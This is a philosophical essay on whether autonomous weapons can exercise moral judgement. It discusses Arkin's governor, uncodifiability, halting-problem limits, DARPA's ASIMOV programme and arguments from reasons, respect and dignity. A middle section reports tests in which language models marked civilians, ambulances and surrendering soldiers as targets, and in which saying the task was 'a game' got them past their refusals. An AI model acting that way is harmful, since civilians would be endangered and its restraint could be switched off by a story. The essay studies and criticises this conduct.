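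They could instead protect every soldier who poses no immediate threat, but this would also cover sleeping sentries, generals at their maps and artillery crews between shots. The law permits attacks on all of them, and few armies would give that up. Or they could add a category that Arkin's governor lacks, for attacks that the robot may make but need not. Something would then have to decide when the robot uses that permission, and rules for that decision would run into the same problem.

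*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to automate this kind of patching. Starting from a rule, a language model generates a situation that challenges it and a yes-or-no question about what the robot should do. The researchers use the question to generate an amendment that makes the rule more general. A computer can repeat this process far more often than a committee of lawyers could, but the process finds only the counterexamples that the model can generate.

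McDowell's prediction is therefore plausible for any code that people could write and check. But it is a generalisation from failed attempts rather than a proof, and it has little bearing on programs in general. Because a brain is finite, some enormous program would produce the same verdicts as a good person, unless the brain does something that no computer can do. That program might consist of billions of numbers and contain nothing we would recognise as a principle.

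"Codifiable" seems to have two senses in this argument. If a code is a set of principles that people can state, McDowell may well be right that moral judgement has none, but a machine doesn't need one. Nobody can state the principles by which they recognise a friend's face, yet trained networks recognise faces. If a code is any program at all, machines certainly need one, but then Purves and his colleagues would have to show that no program could match human judgement, which McDowell's argument doesn't show.

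Danaher raises a version of this objection. He points out that in machine learning the programmer supplies rules for generalising statistically from sample cases, and the machine works out its own moral principles from the cases. He also mentions brain emulation, which would copy a human brain in software, but says the technique is in its infancy.

Purves and his colleagues might answer that judgement requires something no program has, though they don't commit themselves to what that is. Their candidates include conscious experience, practical wisdom and the capacity for *wide reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together. Danaher considers such claims about what machines can never do too uncertain to support the conclusion. If the missing requirement is consciousness, it no longer matters much whether moral judgement can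 be codified, because a machine without consciousness would lack moral judgement even if it gave the right verdict every time.

### Codes that are good enough for a narrow task

Arkin can accept that no complete moral code exists. His *bounded morality* requires only a code good enough for a few tactical situations, and the uncodifiability argument doesn't rule that out.

Chess shows why a narrow task helps. Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a good move for a player who wants to win is just one that makes winning more likely, so a chess program needs no wider idea of goodness. Some military tasks are nearly as narrow. Don Howard, a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons in an essay for Dakota Digital Academy, gives the example of Brimstone, a British missile that can find its own targets within a set field of fire. It has to tell categories of vehicle apart, such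 as battle tanks and passenger cars, while he says an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions.

But a narrow task can still produce McDowell's kind of case. A designer can have the robot hold its fire when no rule covers a situation. That safeguard doesn't help when a rule covers the situation but gives the wrong answer, as with Orwell's soldier, because nothing in the program marks the case as unusual.

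How much a code's moral mistakes matter depends on how often it makes them. Suppose a code gives a morally wrong answer in one encounter in 10,000 on the open sea and in one in 100 at a checkpoint, and that a robot has 5,000 encounters a year in each place. On average, it would make one such mistake every two years at sea and fifty a year at the checkpoint. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. An army deciding whether to use the robot needs to know them, and the uncodifiability argument implies only that they are above zero.

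Although Arkin might say that the laws of war already provide a good enough code, Schieman, writing in the journal *Existenz*, doubts that even following those laws is a modest task. The rules are of different kinds, and their terms change meaning with context. An agent also has to reconcile each application of a rule with similar past cases and with the rest of the law, which is the hardest part to program. Schieman compares this process to reflective equilibrium. These difficulties are serious for a rule against "excessive" harm, but they hardly affect a no-fire zone with fixed coordinates.

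Lawyers disagree about whether the law should become more like a computer program. *Double Elevation* defends a law of war that cannot be reduced to an algorithm and has room for emotion and imagination. MacIntosh (2016) argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating it, and considers how this might work whether or not law consists of unambiguous rules. But he also thinks that robots could take part in some elements of law and morality only if they could set their own goals and care about achieving them.

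### A choice that no program can always get right

Fleischman's objection to the governor relied partly on a mathematical result from *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014). The result is much narrower than a proof that machines can't be moral, although it sounds like one.

In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She seems to have reformed, but the software might contain a hidden instruction that sends a train onto a track where people are working. She hands over the full source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it is malicious. Only one choice is right, and the code contains all the information needed to determine which.

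The proof that no guard program always chooses correctly starts from the halting problem. Suppose a program A could determine, for any program B and any input, whether B eventually stops. Then we could build a program A′ that takes the code of B as input and runs A to determine whether B would stop if given its own code. A′ then runs forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no.

A′ can be given its own code as input. If A′ then stops, A should have returned yes, which would have made A′ run forever. If A′ runs forever, A should have returned no, which would have made A′ stop. Both cases are contradictory, so A can't exist.

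The engineer could hide any program B in her switch software. On each input, the software runs B for as many steps as the input has characters, and diverts the train only if B has stopped by then. The software always finishes, so the guard can't catch it by looking for endless loops. But it is malicious if and only if B would eventually stop. A guard that judged every such program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

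So for every possible guard program, there is some software that it misjudges or never finishes judging. A guard that tried every input in turn would eventually catch any malicious program, but it would never finish clearing an honest one, so it would keep the innocent engineer in custody forever.

The result does not show that people would do better, and Englert and colleagues say they make no claim about a human guard. They also acknowledge that programs can settle many individual cases, and a sensible guard might accept only software written simply enough to check.

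More importantly, the guard in the example fails because it can't compute whether the engineer's software is safe, not because the moral rule is hard to state. The rule is to release her if the software is safe and hold her if it isn't. The proof therefore doesn't support McDowell's claim about moral rules, although people sometimes mention the two together.

Englert and colleagues also apply their result to the robot itself, and suggest that its moral behaviour may be hard to predict or verify. No single method could certify every possible ethical component, but engineers can build a component simple enough to check. Arkin's governor is a good candidate because it uses a short list of true-or-false conditions. A component trained to make moral judgements would be much harder to check.

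### Howard's case for moral learners

Howard agrees that nobody can write a rule for every contingency and that this limits where weapons like Arkin's could work. He proposes adding neural networks, which engineers would train on examples until the machine had something like habits of moral response, much as parents bring up children. He takes the idea from virtue ethics, which puts a good person's character before rules or calculations of consequences, and credits Wallach and Allen with exploring it earlier.

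Arkin objects that training makes the machine's moral competence a black box. The robot couldn't reconstruct a justification for its choices, an ability he considers a minimum requirement for a moral machine, and its operator couldn't reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they rationalise after the fact when pressed for reasons. He asks why anyone should demand more of robots, and points to research on explaining what neural networks do.

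His reply is fair as a comparison with people, but it doesn't help an engineer much. If a robot wrongly fires on a funeral, investigators need to know what in the network caused the verdict, because otherwise they can't repair it or predict where it will fail next. A plausible story produced afterwards won't reveal that cause, so the research Howard mentions would have to find the real causes.

Other critics ask whose morality the machine should learn. Howard answers that moral diversity among robots is as valuable as it is among people, so health-care robots in Saudi Arabia and North America might rightly have different habits about touching patients. For weapons, he thinks the laws of war already provide a consensus. But that consensus is about rules, and he argued for training machines because the rules don't cover everything. The people who choose the training examples may well disagree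 about the cases the rules leave open.

### Why a learned judgement is harder to separate

In Arkin's governor, the rule about cultural property is a record that an engineer can read, edit or switch off without changing the other rules. A trained network has no such record, and the numbers that produce its judgement about a cemetery also help produce its judgement about a convoy. Retraining the network to correct one judgement may change others, so engineers have to test everything again.

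Engineers can still put the network in a separate component between the controller and the weapon, as Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut did with their robot arm. But they can't write down what this check does, and can only run it on examples and observe the results.

A network that judged as people do would probably also need more information than the governor gets. Orwell responded to the sight of a frightened, half-dressed man rather than applying a principle to the label "combatant, trousers down". A network trained to respond to such sights would have to work from images, and so do much of its own recognising. Its designers would then have to choose, as with the governor, between sharing the targeting software's perception and paying for a separate system.

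Learning may also continue after the robot enters service. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. That seems sensible, but if a robot revises its judgement after every reprimand, its judgement will differ somewhat from what engineers tested.

Some designs keep part of the judgement open to inspection. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military rules, suggests training small models solely to flag breaches of doctrine in the output of larger planning systems. Such a model would be close to a learned governor, and should be easier to test than a general moral learner because its task is narrow.

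*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) keeps proportionality and force protection (the safety of one's own side) as explicit considerations. The weapon runs many simulated scenarios, uses them to derive the weight of each consideration, and then decides whether to fire. But the method assumes that the weapon already recognises its targets and has a reliable score for proportionality, and producing that score is much of the difficulty in making the judgement.

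### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

If engineers can't read a component's judgement, they need a good way to test it. DARPA is trying to develop one through its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to quantify how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. DARPA (2024) says the programme builds no weapons and designs no algorithms for them. Seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, are building simulations that can generate many increasingly difficult variations of a scenario.

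Kitware (2024) received $3.9 million for a benchmark of how well a system's behaviour matches military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month, two-phase programme and compares its intended scale to technology readiness levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate a technology's maturity.

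DARPA's official summary of the *ASIMOV* programme lists aims but no results. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the outset, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work, but sometimes the ethical action is to go against that intent, so a single score for both obedience and restraint could hide a failure of either one.

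*REBAR* (2026) shows what such a measurement might look like, using the same ideas of difficulty and readiness. It tested an agent that identifies targets from a drone's images in 215 generated simulation scenarios, where combinations of time of day, rain, fog and altitude produced 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The agent classified the objects relevant to its mission well and usually accomplished the mission. But it scored poorly on refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in low-difficulty scenarios, and *REBAR* concludes that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

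That is a useful warning, and an overall success rate would have hidden it. The measure of difficulty is less convincing if it is meant to capture moral difficulty. Rain and fog make it harder to see who is there, but they don't make it harder to decide what one owes those people. Orwell's case would have been just as hard on a clear day at close range.

### Language models on military tasks

Language models are the most general learners built so far, so they are a natural place to look for learned moral competence. Some tests measure their knowledge of military rules. *ARMOR 2025* does this with multiple-choice questions, and warns that a good score should be read as competence at structured decisions, "not as readiness for autonomous use". The questions don't involve long plans or uncertain sensor readings. The paper still recommends using the test to screen models for military purchasing.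 Rejecting models with low scores is reasonable, as long as a high score isn't enough for approval.

Other tests measure what models do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 act as nations in 90 multi-turn simulated conflicts. It counted how often they chose civilian targets and how often dual-use ones, which serve both civilian and military purposes. It also recorded the average and maximum civilian harm they accepted. Newer models have since replaced these three, but the method is valuable because it measures discrimination and tolerance of civilian harm separately.

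Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested newer models. The company built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics, and asked the models to mark targets in images from almost 200 camera views. The models rarely refused, and they often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. When a model did refuse, telling it that it was playing a game almost always made it comply.

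In another task, the models reported whether people were visible in a drone's images. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw an image of the result. Most of them continued the task. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and images of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that one scene seemed to show casualties and added "that's fine, just report".

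The third task used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Many models marked the school as a target. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* ("Neural networks have learned to choose targets for killing"), a news report on the study, says that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 70% of cases in one scenario.

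These findings are alarming, but it is hard to tell which kind of mistake they show. A model that marks the school may not have recognised it as a school, which would be an empirical mistake. Continuing after casualties is not always wrong, because soldiers continue after lawful strikes. The clearest candidates for moral mistakes are the cases involving surrendering soldiers and ambulances, provided that the models recognised them as such. Vals AI didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the laws of war, so the study provides little evidence of how well a model would enforce those laws if that were its job.

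The effect of the game story is ambiguous too. Marking targets isn't wrong if a model has good reason to think nobody can be hurt, but the story came from the person who wanted the targets. A weapon whose restraint depends on such a story has the same weakness as a governor whose planners can raise a target's military necessity from 2 to 5, and changing a sentence is even easier than changing that rating.

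Bounded morality also requires a machine to stay within its bounds, and developers can't yet assume it will. Some of the models in Vals AI's strike task stopped after seeing casualties, but presenting the task as a game usually made them continue.

### Telling judgement from imitation

Even a model that did well on all of these tests might only be imitating good judgement. *Why machines cannot be moral* argues that engineers could at best produce a "shallow simulacrum of ethics", partly because the force of an ethical claim depends on the life of the person who makes it. Sparks thinks that a machine trained to predict human moral verdicts would only copy the judgements of imperfect people at one time and place. He thinks real moral judgement requires being able to step back from any goal and ask whether it is good to pursue it. He sees no reason to think that a machine could never do this,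 but he doesn't think training on verdicts will produce one that can.

Engineers can test for the less philosophical kind of imitation, in which a machine has learned what bad cases usually look like but not what makes them bad. They would show it pairs of scenes that differ in one respect. Good judgement should respond to the differences that matter and ignore the rest:

| Change to the scene | Should the verdict change? |
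|---|---|
| An enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands | Yes |
| The men loading a truck are carrying stretchers instead of mortar shells | Yes |
| The two armies swap names, and everything else stays the same | No |
| The operator describes the same footage as a game | No, unless there is good independent evidence that it is one |

The scenes would have to be new, because a machine could have memorised published ones. People should agree on the correct answers before the test and leave out pairs of scenes on which thoughtful judges disagree. The machine should also have to act on its verdicts, since a model that correctly answers a question about ambulances may still mark one as a target in an image.

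Such a test would need to be large. If the true rate of moral mistakes is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent scenes is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r after a perfect score, testers need

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which works out at roughly n ≥ 3 / r.

Testers would therefore need about 3,000 scenes without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one mistake in 1,000, and the scenes would have to resemble what the weapon will meet in war. The cases that worry McDowell are hard to include because nobody has thought of them. If testers could list them all, programmers could have written rules for them.

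Passing would be good evidence that the machine responds to the right features, at least in scenes like those tested, but not that it understands or cares about them. At this step, whether it understands or cares matters only if it affects the verdicts. A machine that relies on surface resemblances will probably fail in unfamiliar scenes, so the people in front of the weapon have a strong interest in finding out whether it relies on them. But an imitation that gave the same verdicts as real judgement in every scene would protect the herdsman just as well. Purves and his colleagues think letting such a machine kill would still be objectionable because it wouldn't be acting for moral reasons, and no test of its verdicts could answer that objection.

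## Whether a weapon must act for the right reasons

Suppose a robot passes every test engineers can devise. It spares Orwell's half-dressed soldier and the herdsman, and kills only people a conscientious soldier in its place would also have killed. Some philosophers think there would still be something wrong with letting it kill, though they disagree about what.

### The argument from reasons

Besides the uncodifiability argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, give an argument that would survive even if a program could match human moral judgement:

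1. Whoever kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. So something counts against letting a machine kill, even when the killing itself is permissible.

Purves and colleagues support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. The *racist soldier* fights in a just war and obeys the laws of war, but he kills scores of enemy soldiers because he hates them. The *sociopathic soldier* also stays within the law and hates nobody, but killing leaves him unmoved. Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel that an army should not deploy either man, and they attribute that feeling to the men's reasons for killing, or their lack of reasons. The sociopath is more like a machine, since he lacks a good motive but has no bad one.

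Armies enlist some sociopaths because screening misses them. Purves and colleagues answer that expecting to miss a few is very different from a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. They think widespread use of autonomous weapons would be more like such a policy.

The cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. Most of us would worry that the racist soldier will shoot a prisoner when nobody is watching, and that worry may influence our judgment even though he never does so in the story. In a fairer test, we would stipulate that he will never break a rule, then ask whether his hatred still gives an army a reason not to deploy him. I suspect many people would still say yes, though with less confidence.

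The second step depends on what it takes to act for a reason. On one common theory, it takes a desire and a belief. For example, a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. On another theory, she has to regard something, such as the stuffiness of the room, as counting in favour of opening it. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say that acting for a reason requires mental states, which probably require consciousness.

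In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) objects that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though these are not human reasons and will be hard to determine. This may be partly a disagreement about words. Rust can be the reason a bridge collapsed even though the bridge had no reason for collapsing. "Target is within a kill zone" helps explain why Arkin's governor allows a shot, but the dispute is about whether the robot shoots *for* that reason. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are just states that play a certain role in producing behaviour could say it does. The second step therefore depends on a contested theory of the mind as well as a fact about robots.

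### How much the objection weighs

Purves and colleagues claim that there is a strong moral reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, and that better engineering would not remove it. They do not argue for an absolute ban, because the reason could be outweighed if the machines did much better than soldiers, for example by making fewer mistakes.

They do not say how many lives it would take to outweigh it. Suppose that soldiers would kill 100 enemy fighters and 10 civilians in a campaign, all for the right reasons, while robots would kill the same 100 fighters and only 5 civilians. Using robots saves 5 civilians at the price of 105 killings for no reason. If w is the weight of each such killing, measured in civilian deaths, robots are better when

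105 × w < 5, which means that w must be less than 1/21.

On these figures, someone who thinks the attacker's reasons matter a little could easily accept robots, unless they give those reasons as much as a tenth of the weight of a civilian's life.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow objects to judging robots by whether they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others usually kill three. He thinks we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly, even though they seldom do, because they are able and free to obey them. Comparing totals therefore settles the question only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. But a government choosing between soldiers and robots will cause some deaths either way, and it would need a very good reason to choose the option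 it expects to kill more civilians.

An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. Engineers might build a mine that can tell a soldier from a child, but it would choose its victims without acting for reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies to this mine and not to the ordinary one. They also concede that its ability to discriminate would be a moral improvement, which must be weighed against the objection.

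That concession is sensible, but it means the objection applies only once engineers make the mine more selective. It doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because no human or machine considers the victim at all. It seems strange that adding a check for children should introduce a new moral problem, even one that the lives saved easily outweigh.

Driverless cars raise a similar difficulty because they also do not act for reasons and may sometimes have to choose whom to hit. Purves and colleagues hope that their objection does not apply to cars, although they say an objection to weapons can be sound even if it does. The obvious difference is that a manufacturer builds a car to carry people and hopes it will never have to choose between lives, whereas an army deploys an autonomous weapon to make such choices. Purves and colleagues credit cars with the same advantage they think weapons may have,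 fewer factual mistakes and fewer slow reactions.

The objection is probably weaker for cars because of their purpose, but that hardly removes it when a car's software steers away from one pedestrian and into another. Anyone who thinks that only the number and choice of victims matter in such a crash will want to know why the same isn't true on a battlefield.

### Missiles, commanders and motives

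A cruise missile has no reasons either, but few people object to it on that ground. The natural answer is that an officer chose its target and could have had good reasons. That answer suits a missile aimed at a particular headquarters, but it suits artillery fired at a wood where the enemy may be hiding less well, because the gunners have reasons for shelling the wood but know nothing about the individual men inside it.

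An officer who sends out a robot may also want to stop an enemy advance, and she may have chosen the robot because she expects it to spare civilians. If her reasons suffice for the shells, they seem to suffice for the robot. Purves and colleagues could point to the racist soldier, whose hatred remains objectionable even if a decent officer sent him. But that soldier has his own reasons, which compete with the officer's, whereas on their account a robot has no reasons that could compete with hers.

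The officer's reasons may lack detail. She decided that enemy soldiers in the valley were worth attacking, but she never considered the man holding up his trousers. If we think someone should have considered him, her general reasons are not enough. The same complaint then applies to the gunners, perhaps rightly.

A more radical reply is that an attacker's reasons never affect whether the attack is permissible. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have defended versions of this view. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a hospital. She argues that it would be very strange to tell him to decide by examining his own intentions. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. On this view, the racist soldier's hatred shows that he is a bad man, but his lawful shots are still permissible.

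Purves and colleagues disagree. They hold that acting rightly requires a right intention, and they cite Christian writing on just war, which has been concerned with soldiers' intentions since Augustine. They answer the suggestion that soldiers act only in an official capacity by saying that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she acts on duty. They also note that one can restate their objection as the claim that machines cannot perform acts with *moral worth*, which an act has when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.

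That restatement is easier to accept but proves less. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives children the correct change only because honesty is good for business. His act has no moral worth, yet he does not wrong the children. If a robot's lawful shot is like the shopkeeper's correct change, the man it kills has no complaint beyond those he would have against a soldier. A defender of the argument has to explain why killing is different from giving change. It may well be, since people care much more about the attitude of someone who kills them than about the attitude of someone who gives them change, but that is a claim about respect as much as about reasons.

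### Soldiers who kill for bad reasons

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops because it cannot act for the wrong reasons either. Ordinary troops are likely but not certain to act for the right reason. Judged on reasons alone, human troops would be preferable only if we imagined ideal ones. Young adds that even the case for ideal troops is vulnerable to the argument that autonomous weapons would save human lives.

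Young is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers, but his conclusion needs an assumption about how bad the wrong reasons are. Count a killing for no reason as 0, one for the right reasons as +1 and one for the wrong reasons as −k. If soldiers have the right reasons with probability p, they do better than the machine on average when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > k / (1 + k).

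If killing for a wrong reason is as bad as killing for a right reason is good, the good outweighs the bad when soldiers act for right reasons more than half of the time. If killing out of hatred is nine times as bad as killing out of duty is good, they have to act out of duty more than 90% of the time. Nobody has good figures for how often soldiers act for the right reasons, and a frightened young soldier may not know his own.

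Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the 2015 argument, now concede that it "cuts both ways". If most soldiers acted from evil motives, a concern about acting for the wrong reasons would be a reason to replace them with machines. Skerker and colleagues try to repair the argument by shifting its emphasis from a soldier's actual reasons to his *capacity* to act for moral reasons, which he has even when he doesn't use it.

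### Whether soldiers can give a machine permission to kill them

The repaired argument starts from the *moral equality of combatants*, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war may attack each other, whichever side has the better cause. Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that the doctrine is controversial, and they explain it as a kind of contract without trying to prove it. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, abroad as well as at home, which is why a tourist has to obey a foreign police officer who acts properly. In war, this duty means that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules.

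A soldier does not give up his right not to be killed to everybody. A civilian who murdered him in a café, for example, would still wrong him. On this account, soldiers give up the right only to *duty-bearers*, who can understand moral rules as moral rules and appreciate what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think that a person learns this from having a life to lose and projects that can fail. A robot has neither, so soldiers cannot have given it permission to kill them.

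An officer also can't pass her permission on to the robot. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. For the same reason, an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs or children to kill them. A submarine officer who fires a missile at people he will never see is different, because he makes the decision himself and can grapple with what he is doing.

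One objection is that a crude weapon is only a tool, so its user does the killing. A weapon sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war, the objection continues, must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give it permission after all. Skerker and colleagues agree about crude weapons but deny that a sophisticated one must be a moral agent. It could follow the rules as well as soldiers do by seeing better and reacting faster, even if its moral judgement were poor or absent.

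This seems right about what the weapon would be, but it doesn't explain why the officer stops being the one who targets the enemy once her weapon gets good at telling soldiers from civilians. Skerker and colleagues say that the weapon's in-between kind of agency makes it impossible to count her as targeting the people it attacks, but that is close to what they need to prove. Their argument also has the odd result already seen with landmines, that the objection applies to the careful weapon but not to the crude one.

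Soldiers might also have good reason to agree to face robots. Skerker and colleagues derive the contract partly from its benefits to both sides, such as protection from gratuitous violence. If robots reliably accepted surrender and frightened young men did not, a sensible soldier might prefer to face robots. Skerker and colleagues reply that giving up a right to a machine makes no more sense than giving it up to a toaster. But a soldier could give up the right to the enemy officer and agree to her using a robot, much as a patient can agree to a surgeon using one.

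The repair also changes which of the original soldiers the argument counts against. The racist soldier presumably can act for moral reasons but fails to, so the contract covers his lawful shots, even though his case was meant to show why reasons matter. The argument still counts against the sociopath, at least if he really can't see the moral value of other people.

### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow sees the problem in how the attacker relates to the target. He builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972), which argues that even hostile acts should treat an enemy as a person. A soldier may shoot at a man because that man is fighting. Respecting civilians means acknowledging that they may have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow calls this an "interpersonal relationship" between attacker and target. If a robot picks the target, he suggests,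 there is nobody on the attacker's side of the relationship, and in a sense nobody decides that this man should die.

He concedes that unless the robot is a moral agent, we could just as well regard it as a tool, in which case the relationship holds between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. With a mine, nobody could know in advance who the victim will be, because that depends on who happens to walk past.

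So Sparrow turns to what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet almost everyone regards it as a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people expresses a similar contempt, and cites a survey in which the public was strongly hostile to the idea. He concludes that autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, evil in themselves, and that this justifies working for a treaty to ban them.

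Jenkins and Purves replied in the same journal, in a paper also called *Robots and Respect*, that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is "illusory" and so can't mark a moral difference. If an army can fire a shell over a hill and still show enough respect for the men it kills, it can do the same with a robot. If using a robot doesn't show enough respect, armies would also have to give up much of their artillery and many of their bombs.

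Sparrow's *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) replied to them. As Skerker and colleagues report his position, the robot's own agency comes between the officer and the target, so it is implausible to say that she killed anyone. He also rejects the suggestion that sparing more civilians shows more respect, because this ignores how the weapon treats the people it attacks. Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing. They argue that poison gas and napalm are evil in themselves because they cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. They add that a robot that is very good at recognising surrender would better protect enemy soldiers who had stopped fighting.

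I think the comparison with artillery defeats the relationship version of Sparrow's argument, unless one is willing to condemn a lot of artillery too. The expression version survives because convention might treat two equally distant ways of killing differently. But it depends on public opinion, which is probably less settled about robots than about the treatment of corpses. Survey respondents might have answered differently if they had also been told that the robots would kill fewer civilians. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics might like.

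Even if the argument about disrespect is convincing, a treaty banning autonomous weapons would still need its own argument. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) asks separately whether autonomous weapons are repugnant and whether their repugnance would mean that international law should prohibit them.

### Human dignity

Many campaigners put the objection in terms of human dignity. They argue that anyone deciding whether to kill a person must recognise that person's worth, which a machine can't do. The philosopher Peter Asaro connects this argument with legal rights. Skerker and colleagues quote him as saying that due process includes a right to question the rules and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding".

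Asaro's point is strong in a courtroom or at a police checkpoint, where a person can explain himself, but weaker in battle. A soldier under mortar fire has no chance to question the attack, and the crew firing at him couldn't hear him anyway. Dignity is therefore a better reason to keep a human at the checkpoint than in every air battle.

Some versions of the argument require more of the person who kills. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges critiques that object to autonomous weapons because they are not human, and describes the claim that deciding to use lethal force requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and to risk sacrifice. The risk requirement would also rule out killing by a drone pilot in an office thousands of kilometres from the fighting. Skerker and colleagues require only that the killer be capable of suffering,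 and they admit that experienced soldiers may come to kill without much emotion.

Respect for dignity may favour letting the people in danger choose which weapons are used. The historian Brian Williams has argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Civilians might prefer autonomous weapons for the same reason. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow answers that such consent is close to coerced, because the only alternative is a greater threat to their lives. He is right that this consent can't justify the war. But if fighting will happen anyway, the civilians' preference seems a better guide to what respects them than the feelings of survey respondents in a country at peace.

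### A war with no people in it

Madock tests the arguments from reasons and respect against an imaginary war in which only machines fight. Both countries agree to keep all their people out of the combat zone and to accept the result, so nobody suffers or dies. He argues that such a war must be permissible, but both arguments would forbid it because the robots still can't act for reasons or show respect. He concludes that neither argument explains what is really wrong with autonomous weapons. He doesn't recommend using them, and he wants philosophers to keep looking for the real problem.

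The test seems unfair to both arguments. Purves and his colleagues object to machines *killing people* for no reasons, and Sparrow objects to a lack of respect for human enemies. Neither objection applies to a robot that destroys another robot. Purves and his colleagues also never claimed in 2015 that every use of an autonomous weapon is impermissible, only that there is a strong reason not to let one make life-or-death decisions.

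### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took a very different view of moral agency in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They defended a "mindless morality", in which a moral agent needs no consciousness, feelings or intentions. An agent, on their account, is anything that

- interacts with its surroundings;
- can change its state without an outside stimulus;
- can change the rules by which it does so.

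An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether something qualifies depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider.

They imagine two agents looking after a patient in a hospital. Both monitor her, make decisions and adjust their methods as they learn from experience. One kills her and the other cures her. They argue that an observer can tell which did evil and which did good without knowing that one is a human and the other a machine.

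An autonomous weapon that learned in service could be a moral agent in this sense. Floridi and Sanders separated *accountability*, being the source of a good or evil action, from *responsibility*, and did not think such agents are responsible in the way people are. They held that people could censure a machine by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

Their account is useful for describing what machines do, but it doesn't refute the argument from reasons. Purves and his colleagues could agree that a robot's shot is a source of good or evil and still think something is missing when the robot fires without acting for reasons. Much of the disagreement is about the term "moral agent", which usually implies that a being can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does.

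The underlying disagreement is about what counts as the same action. Skerker and colleagues imagine a robot and a human who reach the same figure for acceptable civilian deaths and then carry out the same attack. They say the two would not be performing the same action, since only the human understands what it means to take a life. The actions are the same if described only by what a camera above the battlefield could record. Sparrow agrees with Skerker and colleagues. He calls ethics "a realm of meanings" and argues that a rule separating murder from lawful killing doesn't capture why murder is a great evil, which one can grasp only through a network of moral and emotional responses. He thinks the idea of a machine behaving ethically without being a full moral agent makes sense only to someone who reduces minds to behaviour.

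If "behaving ethically" just means doing what a good person would do, a robot can behave ethically without acting for the right reasons. A robot that spares the wounded has done something good for them, regardless of what it understands. Whether it deserves praise is a separate question. Orwell held his fire because of what he saw in the running man, and we admire him for that. We would have no such reason to admire the robot.

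### If the machine were conscious

One might answer these objections by building a robot that understands what it is doing. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue that consciousness poses a dilemma for machines that make moral decisions. People worry that robots will lack mental capacities that human moral decisions need, such as empathy. A sufficiently intelligent robot would reduce this worry, but if it had moral standing, creating it to do our bidding would raise new ones. They conclude that it will be seriously difficult to program such machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious.

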